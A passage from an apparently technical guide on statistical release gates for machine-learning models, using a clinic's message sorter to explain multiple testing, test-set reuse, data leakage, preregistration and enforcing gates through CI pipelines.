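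A gate that requires proof for every floor doesn't need this correction. A candidate whose true score is below a floor has at most a 5% chance of passing that floor, however many others there are. But with many floors, the gate can block good releases. A candidate with a 90% chance of clearing each of twenty independent floors has only a 12% chance of clearing them all. To have a 90% chance of clearing them all, it would need a 99.5% chance on each, so the team needs either much larger slices or fewer floors.

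Another option is to combine the evidence into one test, and Kübler and colleagues offer three ways. The first pools all the changed scores, which works best when every task gets slightly worse. The second takes the task with the most significant drop and estimates how often chance would produce one as large, which works best when a single task is affected. The third, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values and falls between the other two. They flag a model if any of the three detects a drop at the 5% level, which could in theory raise the false alarm rate to 15%, although it was lower in their simulations.

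Like McNemar's test, these test for evidence of harm, so a pass doesn't prove that every slice is acceptable. The message team should keep release-blocking floors for the few slices where a failure could hurt someone, and make those slices large enough to test properly. It can combine the remaining slices in a single test or only report them.

### Not enough evidence

A gate that requires proof gives the same verdict to a clearly bad candidate and to one the test was too small to judge. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, therefore adds a third verdict. An agent passes if its whole confidence interval is at or above the floor and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a floor of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its trials gets an inconclusive result after 50 or 100 trials and passes after 200.

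With one-sided 95% bounds, the message sorter passes with at least 1,822 correct answers and fails with 1,777 or fewer. Anything in between is inconclusive, including the candidate's 1,816. The sorter may be good enough, but the developers have too little evidence to tell. If it had scored 1,760, they would have to improve it.

The third verdict, inconclusive, needs a fixed consequence, or people will treat it as a pass whenever a deadline is near. The Exam Room repeats the run and, if the second result is also inconclusive, lets the release through with a note in the record. This rule is quick and set in advance, but the repeat uses the same examples, so it reduces only the prediction noise. The rule also permits slow decline over many releases. For the message sorter, it is safer to keep the incumbent by default until there is enough new evidence, with the amount set beforehand, and not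 to rerun the candidate until it passes.

Gathering new evidence about the drop can require little labelling. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that when two versions give the same answer, the difference is known to be zero without a label. If the true drop is 1.3 points, the team would need about 6,500 more messages for an 80% chance of showing that the drop is within two points. Clinicians would have to label only about 345 of them, because the two sorters disagree on about 5.3% of messages. This calculation splits the 5% risk of a wrong pass equally between the first test and the second, since testing twice at 5% would raise the total risk.

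Those 345 labels can't show whether the candidate meets the 90% floor, because both versions may be wrong on messages where they agree. The clinicians would have to label a random sample to find out. If the candidate's true accuracy is 90.8%, they would need to label about 9,700 more messages to give it a nine-in-ten chance of passing. Improving the sorter's accuracy by one percentage point may well take less work.

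## How many times one gold set can be used

If the team improves the sorter instead of labelling thousands more messages, it still needs labelled messages to test the new version on. It could reuse the 2,000 in the gold set, but the developers know that the last version failed on them, and this knowledge can shape the next version. Testing on the same messages again is called adaptive reuse, and each round makes a pass weaker evidence.

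### What a verdict reveals

Testing many versions on one set would produce some wrong passes even if nobody learned anything from the results. A sorter with a true accuracy of exactly 90% has a 5% chance of getting the 1,822 correct answers that the stricter rule requires. If developers submitted 32 such sorters and their results were independent, there would be an 81% chance of at least one passing. Versions of one system share many of their errors, so the real chance would be lower.

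Developers who see each verdict can use it to fit the next candidate to the gold set. Suppose a candidate falls one correct answer short. Its developers change how it handles messages about rashes, submit it again, and it passes. They now know the change works on the rash messages in the gold set, but it may not work on rash messages in general. They will still keep it and build the next version on it.

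Each verdict is either pass or fail, so H verdicts can produce 2^H different histories, and the developers could submit a different system after each history. For 32 verdicts, that is about 4.3 billion histories. An exact score reveals much more than a verdict. A count of correct answers can take 2,001 values, so reporting it once creates about as many possible histories as eleven verdicts. If the gate reports separate verdicts for the overall floor and the urgent slice, each test has four possible outcomes and uses up the set as fast as two single verdicts.

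### Sample sizes in ease.ml/ci

Renggli and colleagues built ease.ml/ci to calculate how many labelled examples a team needs for a planned number of tests. They start from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a measured accuracy strays far from the true one. For n independent examples:

P(measured accuracy − true accuracy ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

If the team accepts a risk δ of an error as large as ε, it can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

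n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of one point (ε = 0.01) and a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001), this gives 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000 labels.

With 32 tests, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so Renggli and colleagues keep the total risk within δ by allowing each test a risk of δ/32. This is enough as long as the developers never see the results. If they do, the next model can depend on every earlier verdict, and the calculation has to cover all 2^32 possible sequences of pass/fail verdicts.

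| Use of the set | Risk allowed for each possible test | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.0001 | 46,052 |
| 32 tests, results hidden from developers | 0.0001 / 32 | 63,381 |
| 32 tests, verdicts revealed | 0.0001 / 2^32 | 156,955 |

The number of histories doubles with every verdict, but the formula uses its logarithm, so each revealed verdict adds a constant ln 2 / (2ε²), or about 3,500, to the number of labels required. Collecting a fresh set for each of the 32 tests would take about two million labels.

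Based on experience with their users, Renggli and colleagues consider it practical to collect 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 tests, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. Medical messages take longer to label. At one minute per message, one clinician would need more than 2,600 hours to label 157,000.

Comparing two models to within one point takes even more labels, about 267,000 with hidden results and 642,000 with revealed ones. If the models give different predictions on at most 10% of examples, these numbers fall to about 29,000 and 67,000. The difference between the models then varies much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for, so Renggli and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which is tighter because it takes this into account.

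They tried the method on eight successive models that one team had entered in a 2019 competition to recognise emotions in text. Under Hoeffding's inequality, checking the seven changes to within two points at 99.8% reliability would have taken 44,268 labels. With the tighter formula, the competition's 5,509 test items were enough if results stayed hidden, but if verdicts were revealed, the same items could check the changes only to within 2.2 points.

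### The use counter and the alarm

In ease.ml/ci, the test set's owners specify the release condition, the reliability they require and the number of tests they expect to run. The program calculates how large the set must be and counts each use. When the count reaches the planned number, the program sends an alarm and the owners have to supply a new set. They can then give the old set to the developers for tuning later models.

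The owners can also choose to reveal every verdict to the developers, or to send all results to an address that the developers can't read. A third setting reveals verdicts but requires a new gold set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developers have seen only failures, so only one history of verdicts is possible at each step. This setting needs no more labels than hiding the results does, although the set may need to be replaced after a single test. It suits a condition that models rarely meet, such as a gain of ten points.

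A team can also stop at a later pass. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes SparseValidate, which limits both the total number of yes-or-no questions and the number of "yes" answers. If the message team retires its set at the third pass or the 32nd test, whichever comes first, only 5,488 different tests could arise instead of 4.3 billion.

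### What 2,000 messages can support

The message team has a fixed number of labels, so it needs the formula turned round to give the error. With 2,000 messages, 95% reliability and N possible tests:

ε = √( ln(N / 0.05) / 4,000 )

Hoeffding's inequality holds at any accuracy but gives a wider margin than necessary for scores near 90%. The last column of the next table uses the exact binomial calculation instead, with the same 5% risk divided among the possible tests. It shows roughly how many correct answers a candidate needs to show that it meets the 90% floor.

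| Use of the 2,000 messages | Possible tests | Guaranteed error | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 2.7 points | 1,822 |
| 32 tests, results hidden | 32 | 4.0 points | 1,840 |
| Up to 32 tests, set retired at the first pass | 32 | 4.0 points | 1,840 |
| Up to 32 tests, set retired at the third pass | 5,488 | 5.4 points | 1,856 |
| 32 tests, verdicts revealed | 4.3 billion | 7.9 points | 1,884 |

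The incumbent, with 1,842 correct answers, would narrowly pass if the team hid the results of all 32 tests, but would fail if the team planned to reveal them.

The urgent slice can be reused far fewer times. With 32 possible tests, a candidate must sort 199 of the 200 urgent messages correctly, up from 196 for a single test. In the last two rows of the table, even a perfect score isn't enough, because a sorter exactly at the floor has a 0.0035% chance of getting one, which is more than the risk allowed per test. The team would need about 1,800 urgent messages, twice as many as for a single test, to give a sorter with 97% accuracy on urgent messages a 90% chance of passing one of 32 possible tests.

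### Showing developers fewer scores

Developers find a score more useful than a pass/fail verdict because it shows how far they are from the floor. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a way to publish scores safely in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their results on a public leaderboard. Under the Ladder method, an entrant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the previous best. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the displayed score can improve only a limited number of times.

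The Ladder keeps the error on the best score to about (log k / n)^(1/3), up to a constant, after k submissions on n examples. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow like √(k/n). Blum and Hardt tested both kinds of leaderboard on 4,000 labels by submitting many sets of random answers, keeping those that scored at least 50%, and combining them by majority vote. The ordinary leaderboard scored the combined answers much better than chance, although they did no better than chance on 8,000 other labels. The Ladder's score stayed within the range that chance alone would explain.

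A practical version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. For the message sorter and its last candidate, that is 0.51 points, or about ten messages. Blum and Hardt also reran a real photo-rating competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The Ladder's ranking was very close to the original, and the few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant.

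The protection weakens if people can split their submissions between accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with several development groups should therefore keep one best score for all of them. The Ladder also doesn't work for a release gate that allows a small drop in score. If the best score so far is 92.1%, the Ladder reports 92.1% for a candidate that scores 90.8%, so nobody learns whether the candidate met the floor.

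Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, gives developers full access to a training set but lets them query the held-out set only through a program. For each query, the program compares the results on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training result, so the developers learn only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The program stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reduce the budget.

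Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They selected 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. Its measured accuracy was above 63% on an ordinary held-out set, but Thresholdout essentially eliminated this inflation. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were related to the label, and they could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

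The threshold in these experiments was four points, so Thresholdout could report 93% for a sorter that scored 93% on development messages and 89.5% on the gold set. The sorter would then appear to be well above the floor. Thresholdout can guide development, but a gate with a tolerance of one or two points requires a more precise score.

### Recovering unused error allowance

These guarantees tend to require very large test sets, which are hard to collect in medicine. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for procedures that work with a few hundred cases. These procedures reveal only whether each change was approved, and they limit the chance of approving even one unacceptable change.

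The simplest way to keep within that limit is the Bonferroni correction, which gives every possible history an equal share of the error allowance, so almost all of the allowance goes to histories that never happen. Feng and colleagues let the developer give larger shares to the likelier histories, and they pass an approved change's share on to later tests. Suppose the total allowance is 10% and the first test gets 4 percentage points. If the first change is approved, 80% of its share (3.2 points) moves to the next test. Most of the rest is reserved for the test after that, in case the next change fails.

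This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which limits the chance of one or more bad approvals. If the first approval was correct, it used none of the allowance. If it was wrong, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make it fail again. But a developer whose changes all fail gets none of the allowance back.

Two further versions use the similarity between successive models' errors. One adjusts for the overlap between changes tested in a run of failures. In the other, the developer registers an update procedure in advance, such as retraining on all data collected so far, and a program secretly scores the updates that procedure would produce. Good changes pass more easily the closer the real changes stay to the registered procedure.

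In a first simulation, Feng and colleagues started from the best possible model, so that every change made it worse. The simulated developer tried 50 changes against a test set of 100 cases and kept making changes in whichever direction won approval. With no correction for reuse, the gate approved at least one inferior change in 75% of runs. By the end, AUC, a measure of ranking quality, appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 on the test set, while its true value had fallen by 0.025 on average. The procedures that corrected for reuse all kept the rate of bad approvals to the intended 10%.

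A second simulation measured how many good changes each procedure let through. The developer retrained a model on a growing stream of data and could test 15 times on 800 cases.

| Procedure | Average number of changes approved |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Passing on unused allowance | 4.5 |
| Also adjusting for overlap between changes | 5 |
| Also using a registered update procedure | 5.5 |

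The approved model's final AUC was 0.80 with the last procedure and 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction. Feng and colleagues then repeated the exercise with intensive-care records, predicting dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. With 500 admissions in the test set and 15 changes, the last two procedures again ranked first and second. The gaps were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

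Passing on the allowance is worth the extra bookkeeping for the message team if most candidates pass. The team has to set the shares before the first test, along with the rest of the decision rule.

### How much harm ordinary reuse has done

The sample sizes in ease.ml/ci protect against developers who set out to fool the test. In 2021, Renggli and colleagues called this the main limitation of their method, because ordinary developers may need far fewer labels.

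Two studies from 2019 suggest that ordinary reuse did little harm in the image tests and competitions of the time. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Researchers had been tuning models on both for almost ten years. The new sets came from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

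Such a drop can have three causes, which Recht and colleagues separated:

drop = effect of tuning to the old set + difference in difficulty + sampling error

Sampling error was only about one point. The order of the models hardly changed, and the better models generally lost less. Each extra point on the old set went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If tuning had caused the rest of the drop, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

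*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, 2019) compares results across 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants tuned their models against a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The comparison found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that developers who check only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best behave much as the Ladder would make them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, concludes from the replications that the best strategy for doing well on the new test set seemed to be to keep making small gains on the old one.

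These results support reusing a test set for a leaderboard more than for a release gate, because the ranking held but scores fell by several points, and a gate compares scores with a fixed floor. Developers also have a reason to stop at the first version that passes the gate, which is more likely than an average version to have passed by luck. The worst-case table is therefore too strict for most teams, but the 2019 studies don't justify unlimited reuse.

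### Test items in training data

The models in those studies learned from separate training data, whereas language models learn from large collections of text that can include the test. OpenAI's 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, showed that some models have seen the test, and Land's study of reward models found signs of leaked data or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

Counting how often the gold set is used does not protect against its messages leaking into the training data. If the whole set leaks, the candidate can score 100% on its first test. A partial leak is harder to notice. For example, a sorter with a true accuracy of 89% that had memorised about 380 of the 2,000 messages would average 1,822 correct answers, enough to pass a single test.

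The custodian can look for leaks by scoring each candidate on messages that arrived after its training data was collected. This would reveal a full leak, because the candidate would score 100% on the gold set and 89% on the new messages. It may miss a partial leak, though, because the standard error with 500 new messages is 1.4 points and the partial leak creates a gap of only 2.1 points.

### US rules for medical devices

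The FDA gives advice on reusing test data in two guidance documents for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical scans. One covers tests of the software alone, and the other, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers studies of clinicians who use the software. Both treat reuse as a separate topic. Neither is binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

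Binding rules require manufacturers of certain image-analysis devices, including software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, to describe the test methods and datasets they specified in advance. The test set must also contain enough cases from important patient groups to give a confidence interval for each. Neither requirement sets a maximum number of tests.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit their protocols for review before they begin testing. A manufacturer that wants to reuse a gold set can state in the protocol how many times it has already used the set and who saw the results. The agency may treat an algorithm as modified after a change to its training data, training methods or parameters, so any count of uses should treat a retrained model as a new version.

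The FDA has shown an interest in more flexible methods. It funded the research for Feng and colleagues' paper on test reuse, and four of the paper's six authors worked at the agency. The paper doesn't necessarily represent the agency's official views.

### Retiring the set and carrying the floor over

A team should decide when to retire a gold set before first using it. The message team could allow five revealed verdicts. These can come out in 2^5 = 32 ways, so the team needs the pass marks for 32 possible tests, which are 1,840 correct answers overall and 199 on the urgent slice. With the same pass marks, it could instead allow up to 32 tests and retire the set at the first pass. The first rule suits a team whose candidates usually pass, and the second suits one whose candidates usually fail. Under either rule, a sorter needs a true accuracy of about 92.7% to have a 90% chance of clearing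 the overall mark, compared with 91.9% if the team runs only one test.

The counter should go up whenever a result reaches anyone who can influence the next candidate, even if the result comes from a repeat run or an abandoned version. If the custodian reports an exact score, the team should count it as eleven verdicts, which would exhaust this budget at once. The team should also retire the set early if developers have read its messages, if the messages have entered the training data, or if they no longer resemble what patients send.

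The best successor is one the team prepared at the start. Recht and colleagues point out that the cleanest test of overuse would be to collect one large set, split it at random and hide half for several years. They knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The message team could label 4,000 messages, split them at random by patient and seal one half. Both halves would come from the same population and be labeled under the same rules, so the same floors could apply to both.

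Without a reserve, copying the old floor can change what the gate demands. Recht and colleagues give detailed scores for seven CIFAR-10 models. Five of them reach 90% on the old test set, but only two do on the new one. Across all their CIFAR-10 models, the scores follow this line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A floor of 90% on the old set corresponds to 79.4% on the new set. With the new floor, the same five models pass and the same two fail.

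Such a line preserves earlier verdicts, which is useful if the floor had no meaning outside the old set. The message team's floor does have a meaning outside it, because it was based on the nurses' errors. The nurses should therefore sort the new messages too, and the team should repeat the calculation. The nurses' errors on the old set totaled 390, with each miss counted as 20 false alarms. Suppose that on the new set they miss 13 urgent messages and raise 165 false alarms, for a total of 425. With ten misses allowed, the overall floor would fall to 88.25%. But the difference between two such totals has a standard error of about 100, so a rise of 35 could easily be chance, and the team should keep the floor at 90%.

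Whatever the tolerance, the custodian also has to run the incumbent and the earlier releases on the new set, because their old scores no longer serve as references. The results can show whether the team overused the old set. If scores drop more for the latest versions than for the early ones and the nurses, tuning is a likely cause, and the successor set should get a smaller budget. The custodian should finish all of this before scoring a new candidate, so that the candidate's score can't influence the conversion.

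## Registering the gate and making it binding

When the message team replaces its gold set, the custodian has to convert the floors before scoring the next candidate. Outsiders can't check that the conversion came first unless the team kept a dated record. The record achieves little if developers can release a new sorter without passing the gate, so the release pipeline has to apply the gate automatically.

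### What the record holds

The record should let a stranger with the gold set, the scorer and the candidate reach the same verdict as the team. For the message sorter, with a budget of five revealed verdicts, it could read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Gold set | Version 1: 2,000 messages, 200 of them urgent, with the file's hash |
| Scorer | Hash of the program, and the exact version of every package it uses |
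| Metric | Number of messages whose label matches the gold label, overall and on the urgent slice |
| Floors | 90% overall, 95% on the urgent slice |
| Decision rule | Release with at least 1,840 correct overall and 199 correct on the urgent slice; otherwise keep the incumbent |
| Runs | One per candidate, at the settings the clinic will use |
| Missing or invalid answers | Count as wrong |
| Unfinished run | No release; log the cause and run once more |
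| Uses | Retire the set after five verdicts |
| Scope | Every version that will sort patients' messages |
| Waivers | Only the clinic's medical director may grant one |

Teams easily forget to register a rule for missing answers. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) includes a template for registering studies that use language models, in which researchers define a valid output and say what they will do with an invalid one, such as repeating the request once and then dropping the item. In a release gate, dropping items is risky because a system may fail to answer the hardest ones. If 40 of the candidate's 184 errors were missing answers, leaving them out would raise its score from 90.8% to 92.7%.

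The scorer's entry has to include the packages because the same program can give different scores without them. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) describes a program for grading mathematics answers that relied on an outside package. On computers without the package, the program switched without warning to a cruder comparison that would mark 0.5 wrong when the reference answer was ½, so the reported accuracy was too low. The program now stops if the package is missing.

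Researchers can also register what they will conclude. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) registered a statement for each possible outcome before data collection, which left less room to soften a failure later. The equivalent for a release gate is to write down what happens after each verdict.

### A commit or an outside deposit

The easiest way to register the record is to commit it to the team's repository. Git gives every commit a hash that covers the files and all earlier commits. But the date comes from the committer's computer, and someone with enough access can rewrite the history. The commit is therefore convincing only to people who trust the team or already have a copy of the original hash.

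577 Industries refers reviewers of its bid to a particular commit, so they can compare the frozen metrics with the current file. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the time the researchers froze their plan, 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, and the file's hash, but their repository isn't public, so outsiders can check less. Mo and colleagues say that by "preregistered" they mean fixed and hashed in their own repository, not deposited at an outside registry.

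An outside registry provides a date that the team can't alter. Thomas and colleagues used AsPredicted, a website that stores time-stamped study plans. A team that wants to keep its record private can deposit only the hash and publish the record later. It should number its deposits and eventually reveal all of them. Otherwise it could register floors of 89%, 90% and 91% and show only the one that suited it. Depositing the hash takes a few minutes and is worth doing whenever customers or regulators will rely on the gate's verdict.

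Neither a commit nor a deposit proves that nobody tested the candidate beforehand. Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers can run a released language model as often as they like before they register a plan for it. They propose registering the plan first and then using the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this by running 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models and looking for false findings, such as AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. They then registered the experiment and repeated it on six models released later. Across all 20 models, about 73% of the false findings disappeared on the next model. The main registered test used only the first of the six later models. Seven combinations had produced a false finding on the model before it, and six of those did not produce one on the new model. Seven cases are few, but a team can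 apply the same idea with little effort by registering its floor before it trains the candidate.

### Enforcing the record

Suppose the team keeps its code on GitHub, where developers propose changes in "pull requests" and merge them into the main branch once they meet its rules. The release pipeline could work like this:

1. It reads the floors and pass marks from a protected file on the main branch, not from the candidate's pull request.
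2. It computes the hashes of the gold set, scorer and record, and stops if any of them differs from the registered one.
3. It logs the attempt and then runs the candidate.
4. It stores the candidate's answer and score for every message.
5. It blocks the release unless it finds all 2,000 results and they meet both pass marks.

The candidate's developers must not be able to edit the protected file on their own. GitHub's *About code owners* explains how to name people who must approve changes to a file. GitHub reads the list of owners from the main branch, so developers can't add themselves in the same pull request that lowers the floor. The list needs an owner too, or developers could change it first and then lower the floor. One owner's approval is enough, but a team that wants two can use the rule announced in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), which requires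 a set number of approvals from chosen teams.

Even with approval, nobody should change the floor and submit a candidate in the same pull request, because the reviewers would see which candidate benefits. The pipeline can reject any pull request that does both. Developers could also edit the instructions that run the test. GitHub's *Requiring Actions workflows with Repository Rules is now generally available* (2023) describes how organisations on its enterprise plan can prevent this by requiring every repository to run the same workflow (an automated procedure), fixed to a particular commit.

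According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job counts as a success, even if the job is required. Suppose one job scores the candidate and a second, required job compares the score with the floor. If the scoring job crashes, GitHub skips the comparison, and developers may be able to merge the candidate without a score. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* recommends a setting that runs the comparison anyway. The comparison job should then fail unless it finds all 2,000 results. If a whole workflow is skipped, however, the check stays pending and blocks the merge.

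Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had to abandon two rounds of tests because their software's safeguards let through unrecognised input. They recommend that a safeguard reject anything it can't read. Their software also counted each request before sending it, so the total included interrupted requests.

Stored results let other people check the verdict. *Understanding evaluation collections in EvalHub* (Red Hat, 2026) describes a tool that can stop a pipeline when a model's weighted average over several tests is too low. In the sample output, the model passes with an average of 61.4 against a floor of 55, although it misses the separate thresholds on two of the six tests. But the listed scores and weights give an average of 51.9, so the model should have failed. The numbers are only an illustration, but readers can find the error because the output includes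 the score for each test. Users of the tool can change the floor with a single request to the server, so a team has to restrict who may send one.

These controls cover only merging, so someone could still install a sorter at the clinic by hand. The team can prevent this by restricting the credentials for updating the clinic's system to the pipeline.

### Ways round the gate

Developers can run a candidate repeatedly until it passes. If it has a 30% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in five runs is:

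1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

Repeated runs could help the message candidate reach the single-test pass mark of 1,822 correct answers. If it averages 1,816 correct answers with a standard deviation of five between runs, it has about a 14% chance of passing in one run and a 52% chance of passing at least once in five.

Anyone with write permission can rerun a workflow on the same commit for 30 days, according to GitHub's *Re-running workflows and jobs*. GitHub keeps the earlier attempts visible, so a reviewer can see that a candidate passed on its fifth attempt. But a developer could add a blank line to a file and commit the change, and the new commit would show no earlier attempts. The custodian should therefore count every run on the gold set, regardless of commit.

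| Way round | Trace it leaves | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning until the candidate passes | Several log entries for nearly identical candidates | The first complete run counts |
| Skipping the test | A release without stored results | No release without all 2,000 results |
| Marking the check as passed by hand | A pass that didn't come from the pipeline | Accept the check only from the pipeline's own account |
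| Dropping hard messages | A different hash, or fewer than 2,000 results | State the pass mark as a count |
| Switching to a kinder metric | A formula that differs from the record | Compute the verdict only from the registered formula |
| Calling the release out of scope | A version in use that has no verdict | Define the scope by what the system does |

GitHub lets anyone with write permission set the result of a check, but a team can require that the result come from a particular app.

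Dropping hard messages raises a candidate's percentage but not its number of correct answers. This candidate would still have only 1,816 correct answers, and would fail a rule that requires 1,840, however many of its errors the developers dropped from the set.

Switching metrics can change a verdict without altering any data. Zhu and Zhang sent a language model 100 requests to rank ten solutions, and repeated them a day later. The model gave an identical ranking 78 times, chose the same top solution 95 times, and put about 98.6% of all pairs in the same order. The registered rule required identical rankings in at least 99% of cases. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out substituting another measure, so they reported a failure.

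Relabelling a release is harder to notice because the gate never runs. A team might call a new sorter a "pilot" or a "routing tool" and release it untested. xAI similarly cited intended use when its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded one of the company's published limits. An auditor can find untested releases by comparing the versions installed at the clinic with the list of verdicts. The team has to keep that list itself, because GitHub archives check data after 400 days and deletes it ten days later.

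### Registration in medicine

Medicine has used registration for much longer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

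Registration could explain the fall, because it stops researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to call that outcome the main one, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have counted as successes, almost the same share as before.

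But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that tougher comparisons were responsible, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They don't claim that registration caused the fall. Another weakness is that they counted a trial as registered if it was registered before publication. Most of the later trials were first funded before 2000, so some may have been registered after data collection began.

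Registration also fails if nobody compares the published results with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five endorsed a standard that requires researchers to report every planned outcome and explain any changes, yet 58 trials (87%) departed from their plans without saying so. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

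Goldacre and colleagues accepted any change that the researchers had declared, so these figures include only undeclared changes. They didn't judge whether those changes altered a trial's conclusions. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers a later sample of trials, from journals on digestive and liver disease. Of the 285 trials compared, 76 (26.7%) had a major discrepancy in a main outcome. The most common discrepancy was measuring the outcome at a different time from the one registered.

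Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, because people had to match differently worded outcomes by hand. If the record is precise enough for a program to read, a release pipeline can make the same comparison in seconds and block any release that doesn't match.

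### Failed gates that researchers published in 2026

Several groups that study language models have recently frozen gates, failed them and published the result. Mo and colleagues wanted to save computing time by stopping a model's reasoning once it kept giving the same interim answer. They registered 3,520 stopping rules and three gates. To pass the conservative gate, a rule had to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, cut the generated text by at least 10%, and produce some saving in at least 80% of the test conditions. The other two gates allowed larger losses but required larger savings.

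None of the rules passed any of the gates. Only 40 kept the accuracy loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2%. Mo and colleagues had promised not to relax the gates, and they didn't. On the training problems, 478 rules had met the conservative gate's requirements, so less careful researchers could have announced a success. A method based on the model's confidence passed all three gates, so they weren't impossible. At the conservative gate, it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28.2%.

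The registered way of averaging also mattered. Mo and colleagues weighted each combination of model, benchmark and random seed equally. If they had weighted each problem equally instead, the best rule within the accuracy limit would have saved 9.13%, close enough to 10% to make relaxing the gate tempting.

Other studies dealt with failure in ways that a release team could copy:

- For *Before the Choice* (2026), the researchers used their locked test set once and reported the verdict "NOT MET". They carried out later analyses on development data and called them exploratory.
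- *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) lists 14 registered predictions, of which 7 held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. The researchers revised their plan after the first result, but the revision applied only to later experiments and left the first verdict unchanged.
- *Form, Not Content?* (2026) separates runs that a registered gate stopped from runs that never finished, so a failure can't pass as a technical problem.
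- *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) discloses that the researchers froze a word list only after the run, although they had promised to do so beforehand. They also tried a different confidence cut-off after seeing the data, but still recorded the original prediction as not confirmed.

These examples show that researchers can keep to a frozen gate, but not how often they do. If a study is registered only in a private repository, its authors can drop it unnoticed when they dislike the result. The examples are also weak evidence about how companies would behave, because researchers can publish a failed gate as a finding, while a company that blocks a release may lose sales.

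Zhu and Zhang's study shows that people can follow a gate faithfully even when it is badly designed. They wanted to test whether a language model could tell from a partly finished calculation whether the final answer would be right. First, the model had to rank the same four solutions consistently when asked twice. They measured consistency with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and set a floor of 0.90, but the result was −0.63. The model had to answer A or B, and they had swapped the letters' meanings for the second round. The swap tended to reverse the ranking, so the model's bias towards one letter was distorting its judgements.

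They then asked every question with both meanings and averaged the answers. The correlation rose to 0.40, still far below the floor. In about 84% of the tasks, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, which left little to rank. The smallest gap between two solutions' scores was typically about 0.0000000003, while repeating the question typically moved a score by about 0.007. More repetition wouldn't have helped much. In a simulation with 748,000 requests, the ranking failed the gate in all 500 trials.

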